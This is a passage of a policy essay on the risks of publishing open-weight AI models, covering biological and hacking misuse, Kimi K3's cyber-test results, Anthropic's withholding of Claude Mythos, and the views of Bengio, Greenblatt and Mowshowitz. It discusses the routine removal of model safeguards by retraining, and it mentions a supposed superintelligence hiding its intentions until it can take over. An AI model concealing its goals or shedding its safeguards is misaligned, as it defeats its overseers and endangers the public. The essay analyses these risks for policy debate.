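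| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Alexander's figure of six months is about right for hacking but too long for general ability, where two to four months is more realistic. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would give the labs more time, but everyone else would benefit only if the labs told them what was coming.

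Whether a few months are enough depends on the danger. That is long enough for a company to repair its website, but not for a country to develop and stockpile a vaccine. Repairs can also show attackers what to exploit. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users.

### Waiting for the first disaster

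Alexander finds human misuse of open weights "more troubling" than AI takeover, but he still wouldn't campaign against open weights. He thinks people refuse to pay for protection against a disaster until it happens, and then overreact. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for dangers where it would be too late to learn from the first disaster. He includes takeover among these because he expects a superintelligent AI to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning.

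He makes an exception for hacking. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and governments to then panic and ban the models.

He is more worried about bioterrorism, but is reassured that most bioterrorists are incompetent. In the list of past incidents he consulted, the median number of deaths was zero. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly, and he thinks an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make governments act.

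The weak point, as Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two stages. Past attacks give a rough idea of how likely this is. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cite a database that contains 36 biological attacks in 50 years, or 0.72 a year. Going from twice as deadly to 1,000 times as deadly takes about nine doublings. Suppose that attacks continue at random at the old rate:

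| Invented pace of AI progress | Time for nine doublings | Chance of no attack in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Deadliness doubles every four months | 3 years | e^(−0.72 × 3) ≈ 12% |
| Deadliness doubles every month | 9 months | e^(−0.72 × 0.75) ≈ 58% |

The world would probably get its warning at the slower pace, but probably not at the faster one. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would improve the odds of an early warning. But not every attacker would use AI, and investigators might not notice when one did.

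As with Dean Ball's rule, the dangerous weights would already be public when the warning came. That may be tolerable if the model only doubles the death toll of a small attack, but much worse if the first attack to get anyone's attention is a large one.

### RAND's test of chatbots in 2024

The best-known evidence for worrying less about biological attacks was a trial by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute. It tested for marginal risk, meaning whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack more than the internet already does.

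Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers to play the attackers and gave each team one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult that wants to cause a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and chatbot A, and one had the internet and chatbot B. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

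Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements in person before giving final scores. The researchers combined the scores for biology and operations by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a plan had to be good at both. For example, one team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

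√(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have given that team 2.88.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and chatbot A | Internet and chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a difference at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if chatbots had no effect. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

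With only 12 teams, though, the trial could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point, so chatbots could have made the plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 on an average of 3.5 would be worrying. Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team that had chatbot B but owed its result mostly to careful reading of scientific papers.

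The trial is even weaker evidence about open weights. Chatbot A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web, but someone with a model's weights can train the refusals away. Chatbot B answered more readily, but its teams did no better, which suggests that the models of the time lacked the necessary knowledge.

Mouton and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2023 and advised monitoring later ones. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this trial and another recent one were too limited for anyone to treat their results as conclusive.

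A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued from examples that models could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. RAND's 2024 trial remains decent evidence about the chatbots of 2023, and it supports people who thought that publishing models of that quality was safe, but it is no longer a reason to be relaxed about new models.

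### Greenblatt's estimate of the lives at stake

Greenblatt accepts that newer models may help people make weapons such as biological ones, but he still advises against a campaign to keep those models closed. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. He asked what would happen if someone published the weights of a model that could give that much help.

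His answer was that it would kill about 100,000 people a year "in expectation", meaning on average over all the ways things might go. In most years nobody would die. The estimate comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He put that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would give

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

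To reach 100,000 with pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%. Greenblatt may be including some pandemics far worse than COVID-19, since he stresses that a few extreme events account for much of the expected harm. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack with even slight competence.

Alexander's zero and Greenblatt's 100,000 measure the risk differently, so both can be right. The median attack can kill nobody even if one attack in a thousand kills millions. We therefore can't learn much from Alexander's figure about the attacks that Greenblatt fears.

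Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much. The balance changed for him because open models might reduce the chance of an AI takeover. Outside researchers could study them freely, and the public would see what AI can do. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

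With about 8 billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To make up for one year's 100,000 deaths, open release would have to reduce that number by

100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1 part in 16,000

This target looks easy to meet only because Greenblatt's estimate of the larger risk is so high. For someone who expects AI to kill 0.02% of humanity, open release would have to prevent one in 16 of those deaths to be justified, which is a lot to expect from some extra research. Greenblatt likewise says that the benefits probably wouldn't justify the harm if he expected the world to handle later risks well.

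He also gives no figure for how much open weights help safety research. He points out that companies could provide some of the same benefit by giving outside researchers better access to closed models. If most safety research can be done on small models, developers could publish those and keep the largest ones closed.

Greenblatt said he wouldn't argue for publishing such a model, and called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he advised people whose main concern is AI takeover not to argue against release either, partly because fighting the supporters of open models would weaken them politically. Alexander reached much the same practical conclusion a year later, also to preserve political influence. When people who worry about AI say little about open weights, they may be saving their influence for other issues, even if they don't think the weights are safe.

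Greenblatt still thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. Until then, he wanted developers to test for biological dangers, remove virology from the training data, and support better checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

### Casper's case for managing the risk

Casper, a researcher at MIT who works on AI safeguards, shares that interest in precautions. In his talk from about December 2025, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, he praised these models for spreading power and making safety research possible. He also counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately altered to remove the safeguards. He described sexual deepfakes, including images of children, as one of the first areas where AI was doing widespread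 and devastating harm, and said open models were the tool of choice for making the images of children.

He changed his mind only about whether powerful open models would keep arriving. When DeepSeek's model made headlines in January 2025, he thought it would be a one-off, but others then followed every few weeks. That led him to expect more of them, but gave him no reason to think they were safer. "Inevitable" is his forecast from this trend, and he didn't argue for it at length.

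If new open models are coming anyway, making them safer is more useful than condemning them. Casper was most hopeful about removing dangerous material from the data before training. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps of harmful retraining, or a couple of hundred at best. In one study he worked on, models trained on little material about biological hazards were about ten times as resistant to such retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. He called this a proof of concept, because filtering huge amounts of data accurately is hard.

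Filtering, however, protects people only from models whose developers do it. If open release is inevitable because somebody will always publish, the publisher may be a developer who skips the precautions. This is close to Alexander's old worry about Dr. Amoral. Casper looked at what the developers of popular open models reported about their precautions and found little that was consistent or reliable.

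Filtering is still worth doing because attackers will presumably choose the most capable model they can get, and if its developer has filtered carefully, they will have to use a weaker one.

### The US government's decision to wait

In July 2024, a month after Clark's essay, the US government also came out against restricting open weights for the time being. President Biden had asked for advice on the issue, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments before responding. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

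In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, promote them, or monitor them and prepare to act. It recommended monitoring, which meant collecting evidence about risks, deciding which results would call for action, and tracking how long open models took to match closed ones.

There is now much more evidence of danger in biology and hacking than there was in 2024, so the government could no longer reasonably say that it knows too little to judge. But the policy has lasted. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

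NTIA recognized that the main weakness of its plan was that proof of a danger might appear only after someone had built or released a model that posed it. If a closed model always comes first, the government has until a comparable open model arrives to measure the danger, choose a response and carry it out. NTIA's report alone took nine months from the president's request to publication, longer than any of the gaps in the table above. The government could act faster if it agreed beforehand on what would make it act, and NTIA recommended setting such thresholds.

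## Critics and former supporters who became more worried about open weights

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, for work on the deep learning methods behind today's AI. He had long supported open source, but since 2023 he has argued that companies should not be free to publish the weights of the most capable models. He took this position before the US government chose in 2024 to wait for better evidence about open weights.

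Few people have moved in this direction as clearly as Bengio. Connor Leahy went from publishing language models to campaigning against superintelligence, but he never disowned the models. Zvi Mowshowitz attacks open weights more bluntly than Bengio does in *AI #179 Part 2*, but the only change of view he reports there is in the opposite direction. He had expected publishing models to become unsafe at a lower level of capability than it did.

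### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio used to think it was too early to worry about AI smarter than humans. He expected it in 20 to 100 years, and planning for its dangers seemed to him like writing rules for aeroplane safety before the Wright brothers had flown. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Time's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction as "visceral" and reports that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. By June 2023, when Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years.

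Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue with an imagined sceptic, who objects that such fears will harm open science and open source, "which both of us hold as dear". He wanted researchers to keep sharing code and results wherever this did not endanger the public. But he thought society should consider limiting access to large general-purpose systems that someone could turn into a weapon. Developers would then withhold the code, the weights and some of their engineering tricks.

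Bengio was thinking about what ChatGPT's successors could do if anyone could download them. ChatGPT itself was closed, and no disaster with an open model had prompted his concern. He concluded that openness would become a mistake much sooner than he had thought, but not that it had been one so far.

Self-interest doesn't explain Bengio's change of mind well. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described asking himself whether his work towards human-level AI still fitted his values. He told *Time* that it was like learning he had been building a bomb. His warnings have brought him influence, and he chairs the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, but he was one of the most cited computer scientists in the world before he gave them.

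Bengio made his proposals more specific in two submissions to the US Senate. In July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he recommended that only licensed people and organisations should have access to the code and weights of models above a critical threshold of ability. That December, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he wrote that a regulator should decide whether a company could release a powerful model openly. The developer would have to prove the model was safe, as a drug company does with a new medicine. He also suggested an off-switch that the regulator could trigger.

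In the summer of 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI providers to be able to shut a model down in a crisis. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill exempts open-weight models, whose developers could not comply because nobody can build a shutdown switch into weights that people have already downloaded. The bill would therefore cover only models that companies can already turn off.

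### How much limiting access would help

In the FAQ, Bengio invited readers to work out the risk of an AI catastrophe for themselves, with a formula:

risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. B is the chance that someone would then deliberately order it to do something catastrophic, and C is the chance that someone would make it autonomous with dangerous goals of its own. D is the chance that existing defences would save us anyway. With invented values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 70% for D, the risk is

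0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) × 0.3 = 5.4%

Bengio added that allowing only a thousandth as many people to use such systems would reduce the risk by almost as much. Whether it would depends on how likely each of those people is to cause a catastrophe. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that people act independently:

| People with access | Chance that each one causes a catastrophe | Chance that at least one does |
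|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

When dangerous users are very rare, the restriction cuts the risk about 630-fold, close to what Bengio claimed. When they are common, it cuts the risk by only about a third. Limiting access therefore protects well against the rare person who wants to kill millions, but poorly against a model so badly made that it might go wrong for anybody, because a thousand careful users would be enough to trigger a failure.

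Supporters of open weights would say the formula also supports their case, because D goes up if more people can use a model to find and fix weaknesses. Bengio accepted that many safe AIs could help fight a dangerous one, but he wanted proof that they were safe before everybody had them.

A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he also questioned the idea that good AIs would win because good people outnumber bad ones. An attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack. For example, someone could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and the defenders would still need time to find a cure, even if they outnumbered the attackers.

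### Tests of biological knowledge

Much of the newer evidence about biological risks comes from closed models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay by a supporter of open-source software, describes two tests. One, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers the theory behind dangerous uses of science. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on it, compared with 60% for human experts.

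The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 covers problems in practical laboratory work with viruses, because theory is of limited use to someone whose experiments keep failing. The best closed models outperformed expert virologists on it.

This is worrying, but both tests measure what a model knows, not what a person can do with its help. RAND's 2024 trial came closer to measuring what a person can do, but it covered only chatbots from 2023. A trial in which beginners attempt harmless laboratory work, some with a model and some without, would be more informative than either kind of test. The essay also cites a January 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which described models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to obtain biological weapons.

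In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give this kind of help. Dario Amodei has described two layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to refuse, and a separate classifier program checks the output and blocks anything about biological weapons. Neither works on a model that someone runs at home, because the user can train the refusals away and not install the classifier.

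Open models have since reached a similar level of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published on 16 June 2026, and rated it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, well after Claude Opus 4 came out. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as at other subjects, anyone can now download the kind of model that worried Anthropic.

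That condition is uncertain, because general ability is only a rough guide to ability in virology. But GLM-5.2's protections were weak to begin with. CAISI found that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the protections on the American models it used for comparison. The lack of a known disaster since then is also not very reassuring, because even Ryan Greenblatt's high estimate of the harm was consistent with no deaths in most years.

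Openness also helps the people who study these dangers, as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI argued to US senators. Bengio largely agrees. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said his own group used the leading open models. He also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which lists 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer.

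His alternative for the most dangerous models is to let trustworthy researchers examine the code under controls that stop them from taking it away. Mowshowitz likes a similar idea, in which researchers can examine a model's internals without the company releasing its weights. This would preserve much of the research, but somebody would have to decide who counts as trustworthy, and a company making that decision could turn away its critics. EleutherAI's volunteers, who began as an online chat group, might never have qualified.

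### The release of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, started the argument of summer 2026. Krywko reported that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and within three days stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but worse than Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol.

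Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few people own a computer that can run K3, but criminals with some money could rent one.

Moonshot AI also released a technical report and three of the tools behind its training system, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Publishing the tools slightly weakens Scott Alexander's argument that people who download a model cannot improve on it, though a rival would still need the chips, data and staff.

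The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | GLM-5.2: 24% |
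| Arbitrary code execution, in part of the Chrome browser | 0 of 41 tasks | Strongest US models: 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | 17 steps on average | Strongest US models: 28.5 steps |

Luck can hardly explain K3's failure on all 41 tasks. A model that could complete 7% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in 20, but one that could complete half would almost never fail them all. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, so the public versions would be less useful to a criminal than the table suggests. CAISI called the results preliminary.

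K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists several reasons for caution. The testers had built a route through the network on purpose, nobody was defending it, and K3 lost nothing by setting off alarms. On the other hand, software can try again. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

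1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A well-run company would probably notice long before the twentieth attempt, but a small one might not. The British institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it a way in.

The security company Irregular got similar results. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches, whereas GLM-5.2 had not solved any challenges in the same set. K3 did not solve any challenges in Irregular's hardest set.

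These results partly support both sides. K3 was far behind the best closed models, as Alexander would expect, but clearly better than what had probably been the best open model a month earlier. The gap was also shrinking. The British institute put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465*. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer for extended attacks.

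K3's weights came out ten days after its launch. CAISI had finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's release. Even a government with the power to block the release of K3's weights would have had less than half that time to decide whether to block them.

### Mowshowitz and the open letter

Mowshowitz's position is less absolute than the heading he gave one part of his response, "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". An OpenAI employee had written that nobody could consistently expect AGI and favour open source. Mowshowitz called this an overstatement, because a person can support open release up to some level of ability. He accepted that people will disagree about the level, and said his own estimate had been too low.

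He expected that within about a year, open models would match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic was withholding. People could repair enough software in time, put up with the damage, or find a way to make open models safe. He ruled out the third and expected a mixture of the first two.

Stephen Casper's results with filtered training data suggest that developers can make harmful retraining much harder, so the claim that "nothing can fix this" is probably too strong for biology. Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses the same programming skill that customers pay for.

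Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also thought it was too early to give up on such methods, though their own example shows the difficulty. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, and people still produced hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The paper proposed common standards, with stricter conditions for more capable models, so that release would not depend on each developer's judgment.

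Much of Mowshowitz's anger was about the open letter Microsoft published in defence of open weights. The signatories argued, among other things, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. Mowshowitz replied that they were borrowing an argument from open-source software, where many programmers can read the code and correct its mistakes. People can't read a model's weights in this way.

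Bengio now doubts that openness makes even ordinary software safer. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that AI can search public code for weaknesses far faster than people can. Code that was safer because everyone could inspect it may become an easier target. He still saw democratic benefits in openness and did not reject open source.

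The same month, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, The Decoder reported. The signatories could cite this in support of their position. The attacking models were closed and controlled by a leading lab, which also fits the signatories' warning that relying on closed models is not safe. But one case cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, and Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most victims would.

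Mowshowitz also questioned the signatories' motives. Companies such as Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft, which sells software and computing, profit when the models their customers use become cheap. That may explain why they signed, but the letter could still be right. This motive poorly explains why Google and OpenAI signed, because both sell access to closed models. Mowshowitz thought those two signed because they had nothing to lose by it.

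He preferred Anthropic's position of requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. This would address the complaint that governments single out open models. Developers of open models might still find the tests harder to pass, since they cannot rely on monitoring users or cutting them off.

### Freedom and the concentration of power

Mowshowitz thinks that dangerous open models would leave people less free, although supporters often defend open weights as a protection against powerful companies and governments. He argues that once such weights are public, a government can prevent misuse only by watching everyone who might run them, and he doubts that any government would tolerate private citizens with the destructive power of a state. Such surveillance would not be needed if the model had stayed closed.

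*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* raises the same fear from the other side of the debate, recounting an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027. Kokotajlo thought that by 2028 a terrorist group using an open model would probably be caught, because an "army of superintelligences" would be working for the authorities. The essay argues that this would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders will defend publicly and no single country could set up in time.

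The essay still does not recommend regulating open-source AI today. It calls open models an important public good and recommends looking for other defences while the risks are still moderate.

Bengio worries about concentrated power too. In his December 2023 statement he warned that a single closed AI far ahead of all others could leave democracy defenceless if an authoritarian government seized it or its owners lost control. He proposed several publicly funded, non-profit labs in different democracies, so that the others could respond if one lab's system became dangerous. In April 2026 he objected that Anthropic alone had chosen who could use Mythos, telling Nolan that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else."

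In the same interview, Bengio warned that open models could be more dangerous than Mythos. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, but thought this did little to reduce the risk. Alexander, in contrast, had relied on a gap of the same length to give people time to prepare. Bengio wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such releases, and an agreement that included China.

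His case against publishing the most capable models is stronger than his answer to the concentration of power. The network of public labs and the agreement with China are still proposals. Without them, restricting open weights would leave the best models with a few companies, which he also considers dangerous. Someone who shares both fears could reasonably want the institutions in place before the restrictions, although more capable models may be developed before the institutions are ready.

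### Whether the new evidence condemns past releases

In July 2024, 17 months after Meta released the first Llama, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that open release was plausibly doing more good than harm to safety, because it helped academic researchers and the models did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz's admission that the dangerous level of capability was higher than he had expected also makes the early open releases look better than they did at the time.

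The newer tests don't change this, because they measured much more capable models. Dean Ball made a related point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He compared the 2026 debate with the one over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the risks of large AI models, and wrote that many of the risks the bill addressed had been largely hypothetical then but were now "happening in the real world". If he is right, it could have been reasonable to dismiss those risks in 2024, even though it was wrong to do so by 2026.

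Bengio noted in 2023 that researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards with little effort and a few hundred dollars. This criticism of the release does not depend on hindsight, because Meta could have run the same experiment beforehand. The result shows that the safeguards were no reason to think the model safe, but Llama 2's capabilities limited the harm that removing them could cause.

The other criticism concerns the original Llama, which Meta meant only for approved users. Mowshowitz cites it as the example to avoid, because Meta gave download links to many people and trusted them not to share the weights, which then leaked. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in much the same way the year before, so Meta had good reason to expect a leak. Distributing the weights this way was a mistake at the time, even if the leak did little damage.

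Llama may also have encouraged later releases. Krywko credits Meta with helping to make open-weight language models popular, so a critic who fears Moonshot's Kimi K3 could partly blame Llama. But Moonshot had its own reasons to publish K3's weights, since US export controls limit its supply of chips and other companies can run the model for customers Moonshot cannot serve.

By 2026 developers could test models for hacking ability, so that year's releases are harder to defend by saying nobody could have known the risks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop attacks on software.

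## Claude Mythos and the second look at GPT-2 in 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic tested how well its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could hack, and decided because of the results not to offer it to the public. It announced the model on 7 April. Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier, so people who remembered 2019 asked whether this warning was a second false alarm.

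### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before equally capable models became widely available, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

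Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave the model's hacking ability as the main reason for holding it back. The company thought the risk of a catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. It added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. Because the decision was discretionary, outsiders had no threshold to check it against.

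Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Withholding it was therefore less dramatic than cancelling a launch. Anthropic hoped to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

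Anthropic released a public version nine weeks later, on 9 June according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. It released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 did not have those safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
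|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Early Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | More than 200 companies and governments |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of trusted partners |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The public |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify, in three tiers |

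Soon after the June launch, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both new models, and by the end of the month Mythos was back only on a limited basis, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### The evidence of hacking ability

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put the model in a sealed environment with a program's source code and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code and ran the program to test its guesses. If it found something, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings.

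Tests compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. One used flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to attack) only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects and graded crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program, on ten targets.

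The model also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000, which many criminals could afford. They might not need much skill either, since Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Jack Clark had concluded from GPT-2 that misuse spreads when a tool becomes simple enough for anybody to use, and Mythos Preview seemed to be such a tool.

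Not every result was alarming. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would have been hard to use in an attack, and the model failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems separate.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes, short codes calculated from the documents about some of the flaws. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its code and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Nobody can judge a flaw's severity from a hash, but security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

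Independent testing also supported the central claim. The British government's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, at a time when hacking ability was already improving quickly. That judgment is milder than Anthropic's description of a "watershed moment for security".

Anthropic's explanation has also stayed the same. In May, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) again named the model's ability to develop exploits as a primary reason for the limited release. They had been most worried that it could join several smaller steps into a complete attack.

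### What Amodei and OpenAI said in 2019

Much of the criticism relied on a phrase that OpenAI did not use in its announcement. The Decoder presented "too dangerous to release" as a quotation from OpenAI, and Marcus used the same phrase in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* to describe the company's 2019 post. In that post, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications", called its decision an experiment, and said the decision might not be right.

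*Mythical monster* (2026), an April article, also describes Amodei as insisting in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare. In the announcement, OpenAI made the narrower claim that its strategy would give the AI community more time to discuss the implications. Amodei may have gone further elsewhere, but the announcement has seven signatories and attributes no words to him individually.

In its 2019 warning about GPT-2, OpenAI asked for a delay and admitted doubt, which is compatible with the harmless release that November. The release would be strong evidence against the warning if OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous to release.

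After Fable 5 launched, Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle". In his view, the company had frightened everyone about Mythos, then added some guardrails and sold it. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark had signed the GPT-2 post before moving to Anthropic, and said they were repeating an old routine.

Marcus is right about the signatures. But Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had safeguards, so releasing Fable 5 fit that plan, even if nine weeks was quick for what it had called an "eventual goal". His complaint depends on whether the safeguards worked, which outsiders often cannot establish. The AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that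 the model was safe to release.

On the day Fable 5 came out, AbuAssar (2026) started *GPT-2*, a forum discussion of an old article about the model. One commenter thought the caution of 2019 was fairer than the warning about Mythos, because nobody in 2019 knew what convincing machine-written text would do. The commenter called the Mythos warning a marketing gimmick, since people now understood the effects of better language models.

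The first point is a sound defence of OpenAI's decision given what the company knew at the time, and resembles Miles Brundage's argument. The second is weaker because years of experience with chatbots reveal little about a model that writes exploits, and learning more about a risk can be a reason for more caution.

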